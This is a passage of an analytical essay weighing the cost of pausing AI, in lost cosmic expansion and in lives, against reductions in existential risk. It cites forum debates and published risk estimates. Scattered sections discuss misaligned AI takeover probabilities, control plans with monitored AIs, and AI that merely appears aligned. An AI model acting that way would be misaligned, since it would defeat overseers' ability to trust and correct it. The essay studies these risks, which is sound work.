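Discounting the future has a much larger effect. At 1% a year, moving the whole future back by a year lowers its present value by about 1%, which is a hundred million times more than one part in ten billion. If the rate were so low that value took a million years to halve, c would still be about 7 × 10^-7, but lives a hundred million years from now would count for less than a trillionth of a trillionth as much as lives today. So an accelerationist can use discounting to argue that delay loses much more of the future's value, but the same discounting removes nearly all the value of the distant galaxies.

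The arrival of rival civilisations is a more plausible deadline for expanding into space. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, argues that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, which would explain why humans appeared so early in its history. Hanson's team estimates that our descendants could meet such civilisations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

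Suppose rivals surround us and expand as fast as we do. If we set out a year late, the border moves towards us by half the distance we would have covered in that year. Ignoring the expansion of space,

c ≈ 3 × ½ ÷ (years until the meeting)

The loss from a year's delay is one part in 130 million if we meet aliens in 200 million years, and one part in 1.3 billion if we meet them in two billion. These losses are about forty times and four times the loss to cosmic expansion. Both figures depend on a model of aliens that nobody has observed, but we can't rule such rivals out. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will get there first.

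A galaxy that another civilisation claims may also still produce value, unlike one that nobody reaches. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out the hypotheses that other civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity expands, and that humanity would produce about as much value with them as the others would. If both are true, a late start loses very little value on the impersonal view, because others would use the galaxies about as well as we would. Rivals therefore raise c only to the extent that they would use the resources worse than we would. They also reduce how much depends on us, as Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?*, because much of the universe's future value would come about without us.

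A small chance of a deadline that greatly shortens the future hardly changes the expected loss from a year's delay, and averaging the different values of c exaggerates that loss. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the future lasts ten billion years and a 1% chance that a deadline cuts it to a million. A year's delay loses a ten-billionth of the long future or a millionth of the short one, and the average of those fractions, weighted by probability, is about 10^-8. But the short future contains only a ten-thousandth as many lives, so the delay loses 3 × 10^36 lives in either case. That is still about one part in ten billion of the expected total.

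### What would make it cheaper?

All these estimates assume that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Value might instead grow more slowly, for example if the future is good partly because of its variety and the billionth galaxy adds little that is new. If value grew with the square root of the number of galaxies, the loss to cosmic expansion would be half as large. If each tenfold increase in galaxies added the same amount of value, a year's loss would fall to about one part in 130 billion. If one galaxy were enough for everything worth doing, losing the others wouldn't matter.

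In 2003, Bostrom allowed for some levelling off in value but argued that delay would still be a huge loss as long as a significant part of the value kept adding up. The loss is huge when counted in lives, but levelling off can still make it a much smaller fraction of the future's total value. Extinction would destroy the first galaxy's value along with the rest, so levelling off makes delay less important relative to existential risk.

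Ord also assumes that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the loss from a year's delay could be smaller, because there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a civilisation could eventually reach. If it strengthened, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, which would set a deadline for any civilisation. Measurements favour constant dark energy but don't rule out either alternative.

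Finally, the best time to use the resources may be very late. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the background temperature will have fallen by a factor of a trillion, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Sandberg thinks using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of up to 10^30.

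A civilisation that gathered matter, stored it and waited for the universe to cool before computing would lose almost no computing time by starting a year later. Some physicists have disputed this idea, and hardware that works at such low temperatures may be impossible. Even if the plan worked, the civilisation would still have to reach galaxies before cosmic expansion carried them away, so a year's delay would still put some of that matter out of reach.

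## Would slowing AI delay cosmic expansion at all?

The cosmic delay cost c, roughly 10^-10 to 10^-9, is the loss from starting expansion a year late. A year's pause in AI causes that loss only if it makes the first interstellar probes leave a year later. For that to happen, the pause has to delay superintelligence, that delay has to hold up the probes, and whoever controls the probes has to want to launch them as soon as they are ready. At each of these steps, the delay can become shorter or longer than a year.

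| What happens to the year | Typical reason | Share of the future lost after a one-year pause, if c = 10^-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on | AI is the bottleneck, so everything after it happens a year later | 10^-10 |
| Absorbed | AI progress catches up, or expansion would have waited anyway | Between 0 and 10^-10 |
| Multiplied | Researchers, investors or institutions don't come back | 10^-9, if expansion starts ten years late |
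| Made permanent | A ban becomes entrenched, or civilisation declines before AI work resumes | All of it |

### Catching up after a pause

A halt on training stronger models needn't stop factories from making chips. If production continued, laboratories would have more computing power at the end of the halt than at the start, and could make up some of the lost time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled this for the period between AI that can automate all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with its square root, so the same AI would do research twice as fast after a year's growth in chips. If laboratories pause for d years, starting s years into the period, a milestone they would have reached at year t arrives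 instead at year t′, where

2^t′ = 2^t + 2^s × (2^d − 1)

A one-year pause at the very start gives 2^1.5 + 1 ≈ 3.83, so t′ is about 1.94 years, or 23 months, and the laboratories finish only five months late. If they pause for a year after twelve months of progress, they finish about nine months late, because they have less work left during which to catch up.

Faster progress after a pause can't save more time than the remaining work would have taken. By the same formula, a ten-year pause at the start delays the end by eight and a half years, even if computing power grows a million-fold in the meantime. A short, early pause may therefore delay the end by much less than its own length, while a long one delays it by most of its length.

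The length of the delay also depends on how the pause is designed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, notes that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so it could still advance if only one were restricted. Restricting both would leave laboratories much less able to catch up afterward. Catch-up also has a drawback for anyone who wants a pause for safety, because each step may be more dangerous when progress is faster. Gan found that catch-up can reduce risk by shortening the time spent with dangerous models, but this assumes that faster progress is no more dangerous per step.

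If only one country pauses, AI progress worldwide is delayed by less than the length of the pause, because other countries keep working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a halt by the United States alone is unlikely to be stable in the long run, because other nations would eventually advance. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader who stopped. On that estimate, a ten-year American pause might set back the world's best AI by only about a year, plus any time lost if the rival then progresses more slowly than the United States would have.

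A pause could also cause a delay longer than the pause itself. Researchers might change careers, investors might put their money elsewhere, and companies might lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. Crewed Moon landings are a discouraging precedent, because none has taken place since 1972 even though no law forbids them.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord distinguishes a delay, which loses a fixed number of years, from a slow-down, which slows progress for good. If damaged institutions made all later progress 1% slower, and civilisation needed another thousand years to reach the limits of technology, it would get there about ten years late, which would still lose only a billionth of the future.

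### Is AI the bottleneck for space travel?

Suppose that probes required an industrial base in space that would take until 2080 to build, with or without AI. Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would then not change when the probes left. This argument assumes that the industrial build-up doesn't depend on AI, but most people who expect AI to open up space think it does, because AI would design the machines and run the factories.

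Surprisingly few people have studied how long that would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a huge population of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked through the physics of replicating probes, argued only that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the reachable universe.

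Damon Binder's study of energy production with abundant robot labour provides the only public estimate of the kind Epoch AI wants. He designed a minimal solar power system that could double in size in weeks. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output takes 44 doublings, or less than four years at one a month. That pace is unlikely to hold throughout, because after about 13 doublings the system would be using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the rest of the growth would have to happen in space. But the estimate suggests that industry could follow AI quite quickly, in which case delaying AI by a year would delay the probes by about a year.

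A LessWrong argument about the Sun shows how a seemingly harmful delay can turn out to do little or no harm. In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), the user jessicata predicted that advanced AI would dismantle the Sun to make computers, probably within 10,000 years. A commenter called David was appalled because he thought most people would want to keep it. He guessed that sparing the Sun would delay expansion by "at most a few years", since a civilisation could build its industry with a modest swarm of solar collectors and then take apart other stars.

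Another user, Raemon, replied that even a two-year delay would put 0.00000004% of the universe out of reach, or, by his count, 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars. The percentage agrees with Ord's estimate of the loss to cosmic expansion, but Ord's count of reachable galaxies implies a loss of six or seven over two years, not 200. David thought the percentage was the figure that mattered, and compared Raemon's position to setting up a world dictatorship to save three lives.

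Ryan Greenblatt then questioned whether there would be any delay. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* calculates that the Sun gives off enough energy in six hours to launch most of the probes anyone would want. Even if the energy needed were a hundred times greater, less than a month of sunlight would be enough, and the harder step was taking apart Mercury for materials. Raemon accepted this and agreed that sparing the Sun hardly mattered for astronomical waste, though he still thought 80 trillion stars would be a big loss.

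Sparing the Sun would barely delay the probes, because they aren't limited by the supply of solar energy. A pause in AI would delay them more, because neither the probes nor the machines to dismantle Mercury exist, and AI is the most likely source of both.

### Would anyone launch at once?

Even with probes ready, people might choose to wait. Paul Christiano has proposed separating deliberation from competition, so people can decide slowly what they want without losing out to rivals who decide fast. In the discussion of his post *decoupling deliberation from competition*, he said he expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space. He had imagined people deliberating for ten years or even a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic. He thought waiting would lose little, and that the main early reason to hurry would be a rule giving nearby stars to whoever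 reached them first, which he expected the world to drop before it mattered.

A pause in AI could delay cosmic expansion even if expansion would have to wait for politicians and philosophers anyway. If people wait ten years *after* superintelligence arrives, a ten-year pause postpones the start of that wait, and the probes leave ten years later. The pause adds no delay only if people can use it to do what they would otherwise do during the wait. Governments could negotiate a treaty on the ownership of stars without superintelligence. But the essay *For A Deep Reflection* proposes that civilisation plan with superintelligent help before it settles space, which could not be done during the pause.

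Christiano also pointed out that ships could leave around the time AI transforms the world, while people at home were still deciding what to do with the places the ships reach. If so, deliberation wouldn't delay departure, and shortening it couldn't make up for time lost by slowing AI.

A long worldwide pause would therefore probably delay departure by most of the pause's length. A short pause, or one by a single country, may delay it by much less. But because c is so small, the difference hardly matters in practice.

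### Ord's analysis of advancing progress

So far we have treated an earlier start as an advantage, however small. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord showed that whether it is one depends on what eventually ends humanity's future.

He imagined moving all progress forward by one year and drew the value humanity produces each year as a curve over time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, and advancing progress shifts the curve to the left. If the end comes on a fixed date, set by something like the death of the stars, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains an extra year at the final level. Writing v₀ for the value of a year now and v_end for the value of a year at the end,

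gain ≈ v_end − v₀

If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through an invention that destroys whoever discovers it, the end moves forward by a year as well. Humanity still skips a year at today's level but gets nothing in return:

gain ≈ −v₀

Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 1,000 just before humanity ends. If the date of that end is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains 999 units and delaying it by a year loses 999. If the end shifts along with progress, advancing progress by a year loses 1 unit and delaying it by a year gains 1.

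The estimates of c assume an external clock, meaning that galaxies recede and stars burn on a schedule we don't affect. On that assumption, a year's delay replaces one very good year with an ordinary one, and the loss is the same whether the future lasts a million years or ten billion.

An accelerationist who argues that faster progress is better because progress has made life better therefore also needs a view about how humanity will end. Ord doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad, and he notes an exception that helps the accelerationist. Speeding up can be worthwhile, even when later dangers come from technology, if advancing progress by a year means skipping a year of danger rather than meeting all the same dangers sooner.

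A pause in AI also wouldn't delay all progress equally. Biology, rocketry and politics would continue, so the world would be different when AI development resumed. Ord calls the deliberate use of such differences "differential progress", and its value depends on which technologies come first. His analysis doesn't dispute that progress is better than stasis, and he says we may still need to protect progress if it is fragile.

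### What if the pause never ends?

A pause could do serious damage to the cosmic future if it led to permanent stasis. If a good cosmic future needs advanced AI, a ten-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent carries a 1% chance of losing that future.

Direct loss from ten years' delay: 10 × 10^-10 = 10^-9 of the future

Expected loss from permanence: 1% × the whole future = 10^-2

A 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent carries an expected loss ten million times the loss from the delay itself. The two would be equal only if the chance of permanence were one in a billion, and nobody can estimate political risks that finely. An accelerationist making a cosmic case against a pause should therefore focus on how pauses end and say very little about the starlight wasted during the delay.

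The 1% loss applies to the future the world would have had without a pause. If AI had only an even chance of making that future good, the expected loss would be half as large as if a good future were certain.

"Permanent" also has a stronger meaning here than in politics. A thousand-year ban would seem permanent to everyone living under it, but the delay itself would lose a ten-millionth of the future. A ban would cause a cosmic loss if it lasted for hundreds of millions of years or, more plausibly, if something other than AI destroyed civilisation before it ended. If the background risk (the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI) were one in ten thousand, the chance of such destruction within a thousand years would be nearly 10%.

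Civilisation might also decline without a catastrophe, as effective accelerationists fear. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one participant worried that groups protected from competition would go wrong and stay wrong. Someone replied that they doubted there was much evidence for widespread permanent backsliding. That seems a fair reading of history, but past societies always had competitors, and a world under a single enforced agreement might have fewer.

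### Do temporary pauses become permanent?

The historical record of research pauses is small and mixed. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety guidelines within a few years. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in 2017.

Other halts led to lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors. Parliament then voted to abandon nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground and is still in force. Many countries have also banned human reproductive cloning, with no end date.

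People choose such examples because they are memorable, so counting them won't give a reliable probability. Still, they suggest that the chance of a temporary AI pause becoming open-ended is well above 1%. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a pause would last a thousand years, because the oldest of these bans is little more than sixty years old.

An AI ban might not last as long as a ban on cloning, since few governments think cloning would make them rich or win them a war. Cheating also becomes quicker as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which a country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after both sides have complied for two years. Ord gives the example of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so no single society could have prevented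 it by abstaining. If AI is similar, stopping it in one place would delay it but not prevent it.

A worldwide ban would remove that protection, because no independent society would be left to try. The ban would also need to tighten over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that, on present trends, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. A ban limited to data centres would probably be evaded, but one that policed every computer might last much longer and would create a large institution with an interest in keeping it.

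The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to extend, so the conditions for ending it matter. If a pause lapses on a set date unless governments renew it, its supporters have to win the argument again each time. But a pause that lasts until somebody proves superintelligence is safe could last indefinitely, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

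## How much risk must a year of delay remove to be worth it?

Suppose a pause ends and AI development resumes. On the impersonal view, the pause was worthwhile if it removed enough existential risk to make up for the value lost in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe without a pause, d the amount by which the pause lowers that chance, and T the length of the pause in years. If a pause lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, d is one percentage point.

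Without a delay, the expected value of the future is (1 − p) × V, where V is the value of a good cosmic future. A delay raises the chance of a good future to 1 − p + d, but reduces its value by the fraction cT, assuming that expansion starts T years late. Waiting is better if

(1 − p + d) × (1 − cT) > 1 − p

When cT is small, this is very nearly the same as

d > (1 − p) × c × T

V has cancelled, as it did when we compared lives with fractions. The exchange rate, which is the risk that each year of delay must remove, is therefore (1 − p) × c. If p is 10% and c is 10^-10, that comes to nine billionths of a percentage point. A whole percentage point repays a very long delay:

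0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 10^-10) ≈ 110 million years

The factor 1 − p appears because delay loses value only if the future would have been good. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe should accept an even longer delay, about 900 million years, to reduce that chance by one percentage point.

These figures count a catastrophe as a total loss. If a future run by misaligned AI would have some value, preventing one gains less.

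### Would anyone wait ten million years?

Bostrom (2003) said that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years", but didn't show the calculation. The formula gives 11 million years if p is 10% and c is one part in a billion, and 10 million if p is close to zero, so he probably assumed a loss of about that size. The estimates from cosmic expansion are closer to one part in ten billion, which would make his figure too low by a factor of up to ten.

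Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, asked how many effective altruists believe this literally and would support a ten-million-year pause to reduce risk by one percentage point. He suspected a fair number would, judging by the votes against his other comments.

Even a strict total utilitarian should refuse the ten-million-year delay, because the formula so far leaves out every danger except AI. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation that never learned to protect itself would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten million years. Bostrom's figure for the value of a percentage point holds only if nothing else goes wrong during the delay. It is useful for showing how little the lost starlight matters, but not for deciding how long to wait.

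### Background risk

AI that worked as intended could prevent many other catastrophes. It might help to deflect asteroids or stop pandemics, or spread civilisation so widely that no single disaster could end it. Each year without such AI carries the background risk b, so the chance of surviving a delay of T years is roughly 1 − bT. The condition for waiting becomes

d > (1 − p) × (b + c) × T

With p at 10%, the results are:

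| Yearly loss from waiting | Risk that a one-year delay must remove (percentage points) | Delay that one percentage point repays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c = 10^-10, no background risk | 0.000000009 | 110 million years |
| c = 10^-9, no background risk | 0.00000009 | 11 million years |
| b = 0.003% | 0.0027 | 370 years |
| b = 0.01% | 0.009 | 110 years |
| b = 0.1% | 0.09 | 11 years |
| b = 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 years |

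At b = 0.01%, background risk removes a million times as much expected value per year as the receding galaxies do. Ignoring the galaxies would change the 110 years by about an hour. On the impersonal view, then, the main harm of delaying AI is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, and its astronomical future with it. The waste Bostrom calculated adds almost nothing to that harm.

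Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a rough idea of b. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses them to compare the dangers of hurrying AI with those of waiting for it. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry an existential risk of about one in a thousand per century, and natural hazards add a little more. Together, these risks come to about 0.003% a year.

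Future technologies look much more dangerous. Ord's estimates for the century are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and one in 50 for other human-made risks. Together they come to about 8%. Spreading this evenly over a hundred years would bring b to nearly 0.09%, and removing one percentage point of risk would then offset about 13 years of delay.

The higher figure probably overstates the harm of waiting, because only the risk that AI would have removed should count. Capable AI might help a terrorist design a virus before it helps anyone stop one, in which case a pause would reduce part of the background risk. The danger from a new technology also depends on when it arrives. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out, governments could slow risky biology and nanotechnology along with AI, and the delay would then expose humanity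 to less danger.

But b also doesn't capture everything that can go wrong during a pause. Civilisation might survive a large war but lose the cooperation needed to build AI safely. The world would then be more dangerous at the end of the pause than at the start. This added risk belongs in d, the net change in AI risk, and could easily exceed b.

### What rates do people say they would accept?

*Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025) compares accelerationists who win control over AI policy to a dog that escapes onto a road. The dog has won the struggle with its owner, but whether that is good for the dog depends on the traffic. Grace thinks both sides mostly want the same outcome and disagree about the facts. Barnett replied in the comments that they also disagree about values, and several people then said how much existential risk a year of delay would have to remove to be worth it.

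| Person | Rate per year of delay | What the rate covers | Delay that one point repays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.1% | All considerations, including wars, pandemics and other shocks during the delay | 10 years |
| Oliver Habryka | About 0.01% | What he thinks society would endorse, in a direct trade of extinction risk for earlier AI | 100 years |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.002% | His own values, with no outside shocks and human deaths as the only cost of delay | 500 years |
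| Matthew Barnett | Nearer 1% than 0.1% | His guess at common-sense values | Nearer 1 year than 10 |

Greenblatt's two rates differ by a factor of 50 because of what might happen in the world during a delay. For the higher rate, he assumed that the US government was already acting strongly against misalignment and delaying AI by many years as a result. He guessed that each further year carried a roughly 1% chance of a shock that left AI development under worse management. If such a shock added ten percentage points to the risk from AI, that 1% chance would account for the whole 0.1%.

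Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, at first read the 0.1% as a direct trade. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. When Greenblatt explained what the figure included, Habryka agreed it made sense. Greenblatt was less sure how governments would choose, because they already seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce by making some sacrifices.

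All these rates far exceed nine billionths of a percentage point. Even Greenblatt's 0.002% is over 200,000 times as high, mainly because it includes some weight for people who would die during the delay. If only people alive today counted, a rate near 1% would be easy to defend. On the impersonal view, only background risk and outside shocks justify a rate of 0.01% to 0.1%.

Barnett said elsewhere that he wouldn't support delaying AI for five years to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the same delay reduced the risk by ten percentage points, he would seriously consider supporting a pause and might campaign for one. He worries about people who would accept the delay for the smaller reduction because they think any reduction in existential risk, however small and speculative, outweighs enormous harm to people alive now.

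A total utilitarian who takes background risk into account should agree with him about both trades. The first removes 0.0002 points a year, but even the low estimate of b, 0.003%, requires 0.0027. The second removes two points a year, which is enough for any b up to about 2%. So people with very different ethics can agree to reject a pause that removes almost no risk and accept one that removes a lot, and they mostly disagree about how much risk a pause would remove.

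### How much risk would a pause remove?

The simplest published estimate is that each extra year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gets this figure by assuming that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years of steady progress to remove nearly all of that risk. Both numbers are guesses, but with p at 50% and b near 0.09%, a year's delay has to remove only about 0.044 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the estimate were twenty times too high.

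A constant rate is hard to believe, because some years are much more useful than others. In the thread under Grace's post, Greenblatt argued for a pause of about two years once AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety but before they are far beyond human ability. He put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at roughly 30% and estimated that such a pause would cut it by about a half, or perhaps a third, which is 10 to 15 percentage points.

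His case depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. He thinks AI might go from matching human experts at AI research to far surpassing them in less than a year. Developers would then have only a few months with AI capable enough to help with the hardest alignment problems before they had to hand the work over to AI entirely. During those months, they might devote about 7% of their effort to alignment. With two extra years and 70% of their effort, they would have about ten times as long and devote about ten times the share of effort, so they would do about a hundred times as much alignment work.

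Halving the risk looks fairly modest for a hundredfold increase in work, because that is between six and seven doublings, and each would need to reduce the remaining risk by only about a tenth. The estimate would still be wrong if more work didn't help, for instance because researchers couldn't tell an aligned AI from one that was good at appearing aligned.

Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thought that useful safety research depends on seeing how AI behaves as companies develop it and people use it, and that a pause would interrupt this learning. He also thought theoretical research on LessWrong had contributed almost nothing to the safety of existing AI. He feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free and less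 dynamic.

Barnett and Greenblatt disagree less about extinction than a reader might infer from these numbers. Greenblatt put the chance that AI causes human extinction at only about 6%, because he thinks AI that took power would often leave people alive. They disagree much more about what a pause would do, partly because they have different pauses in mind. Barnett's pause would interrupt the connection between building AI and using it. Greenblatt's would stop only the growth in general capability, while businesses kept finding uses for existing systems and researchers kept studying them. Greenblatt also argued that very rapid progress would disrupt what people learn from existing systems, since lessons from one generation of AI might no longer apply to the next a few months later.

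Barnett's objection is strongest against early pauses. It resembles Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from. The objection is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

On the impersonal view, requiring a pause to reduce risk "meaningfully" also sets a high bar. If p is 4% and b is 0.1%, a year's pause has to remove only about 0.1 percentage points, or one fortieth of the risk. If b is 0.01%, a four-hundredth is enough. Someone could agree with Barnett that a pause would barely help and still favour one. Barnett himself requires a larger reduction because he gives most weight to people alive now. In the same discussion, he said that even a long, well-timed delay would remove only a tiny amount of risk, but acknowledged that he had given little justification for this.

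Greenblatt gave more detailed reasons, but his numbers are judgements too. Nobody has measured how the risk of AI takeover falls as safety research accumulates, and nobody can run an experiment to find out, so it makes sense to give some weight to both views. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a two-year pause would remove ten percentage points of risk, and a 90% chance that it would remove nothing. The expected reduction is one percentage point. With p at 30% and b at 0.1%, a two-year pause would have to remove only 0.14 percentage points to be worth it. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if Greenblatt is probably wrong, as long as pausing is unlikely to do serious harm.

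Greenblatt (2025) later estimated the risk under a wider range of responses in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which describes five plans in order of how much political will they require. Plan A allows about ten years for safety work, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C at most about nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside an AI company, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a serious effort. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

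The 68-percentage-point reduction may not all come from the ten years of delay. A government willing to hold AI back for a decade would probably also insist on better security and monitoring, and a company under Plan E might waste any extra time. Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better, which suggests he considers a decade's delay valuable but unlikely.

### How long should a delay last?

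Removing one percentage point of risk might justify a century of delay, but each additional year is worthwhile only if the risk it removes outweighs the value lost by waiting. The first years will probably remove the risks that are easiest to remove, so later years would remove less.

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and halves every ten years while researchers work on it. The first year of delay removes 1.3 percentage points, far more than the background risk it adds. Later years remove less and less. If the background risk b is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to 1.4%. If b is 0.01%, the best delay is about 71 years. If there is no background risk and waiting only loses us receding galaxies, the best delay is around 270 years, because by then almost no risk from AI remains.

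Faster research shortens the best delay. If b were 0.1% and the risk halved every two years, roughly the rate in Greenblatt's more optimistic estimate, the best delay would be about 12 years. Such quick progress might not last, but the calculation shows how someone can care about the cosmic future and still want a delay of ten years rather than ten million.

The AI Futures Project also recommends a decade's delay. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's Thomas Larsen said this would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

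Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would keep raising a shared limit on AI capability rather than stop development for the whole decade. In the mid-2030s they would hold AI at about the level of the most talented humans. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment in guarded data centres, while people and other AIs watched them. This partly answers Barnett's objection, because researchers would be learning from powerful systems in use.

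Alexander's main reasons for not waiting much longer have little to do with astronomy. The agreement might collapse, as many arms control agreements have. Either country might also hide some of its chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret programme running on the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needed a large data centre. He also expects the risk from AI to fall during the delay while the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay rises, until waiting any longer does more harm than good. If this were his only reason, he would wait somewhat longer, but still "decades and not centuries".

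We can't use the scenario to estimate how much risk a ten-year delay would remove, because it assumes that America makes only good decisions, and its successful ending was chosen to illustrate a goal. It is more useful as a list of what would have to go right.

### How could a pause raise the risk?

So far we have treated d as positive, but a badly made pause could make it negative. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence lists many ways this could happen. Governments might pause too early, learn little, and be less willing to pause when it would help. Regulations might reward paperwork over safety. If a ban exempted national security, work could move from companies into more secretive military programmes. Developers might move to less careful countries or go underground.

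A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI, without better AI to defend against it. If a pause caused a recession, people might see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would make cooperation harder. And a campaign for a pause could provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers.

The most discussed danger is a hardware overhang, a surplus of cheap, powerful chips that builds up while nobody uses them to train stronger models. An overhang could let laboratories catch up quickly, and could also let many more of them take part. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that small organisations might then be able to build superintelligence without being able to afford a safety team, and that governments would find it harder to monitor or coordinate so many developers. It suggests slowing hardware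 progress as well. Letting a few large companies stay ahead would also avoid the overhang, but would leave less time for alignment.

Supporters of a pause reply that most of these describe failed pauses. They say a successful pause would cover military projects and restrict chips and algorithms, and that governments would lift it only once they agreed it was safe to go on. But governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so the failures have to count in proportion to their probability.

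The more risk a successful pause would remove, the higher the chance of failure we can accept. Suppose a botched pause would add five percentage points to the risk from AI. If a successful two-year pause would remove ten points, as on Greenblatt's lower estimate, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of botching it exceeds about 65%. If success would remove only a tenth of a point, a 2% chance of botching it is enough to cancel the benefit. Someone who shares Barnett's doubts about safety research therefore has good reason to worry about overhangs and military secrecy, even if these problems are unlikely. The calculation should also include the chance that a pause never ends. With p at 30%, a 1% chance of permanence is as bad as adding 0.7 points of risk, which is five times the background risk of a two-year delay but much less than the ten points Greenblatt hopes a pause would remove.

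The design of a pause affects what it achieves and how likely it is to fail. A conditional pause, for example, would begin only when tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and end when its developer can show that the danger is under control. Compared with an immediate halt, this would give researchers stronger models to study, and governments might find it easier to agree on because nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. It might also last longer, since the evidence of danger would be clearer by the time it began.

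A conditional pause can start too late if the tests miss a dangerous ability, or if AI improves so quickly that it passes the threshold before anyone can respond. Developers can reduce this risk by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, but they would then pause sooner and have weaker models to learn from.

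## What if only people alive today count?

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, then on a person-affecting view a year's delay loses about 0.75% of the people who matter, while extinction loses all of them. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces extinction risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

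The earlier condition for waiting still works if we replace background risk and the cosmic delay cost with m, the share of people who die each year:

d > (1 − p) × m × T

With p at 10% and m rounded up to 1%, a year's delay has to lower p by 0.9 percentage points. That is a hundred million times the reduction needed to make up for the receding galaxies.

This is a demanding rate, but some pauses would meet it. Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed two-year pause would cut a 30% risk by at least ten percentage points, and it would need to cut only 1.4 points to meet the rate. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk by a tenth of a point should reject it.

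The 1% rate depends on generous assumptions about AI. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, or if other medical research would soon have prevented half of them anyway, the rate would be about half as high. The rate also treats all deaths as equally bad, although most people who die are old. If AI cured their diseases without making them younger, each might gain ten years, whereas the average person would lose about forty years to extinction. Measured in years of life, the rate would then be closer to 0.25%. Finally, the rate treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths.

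### What Bostrom said in 2003

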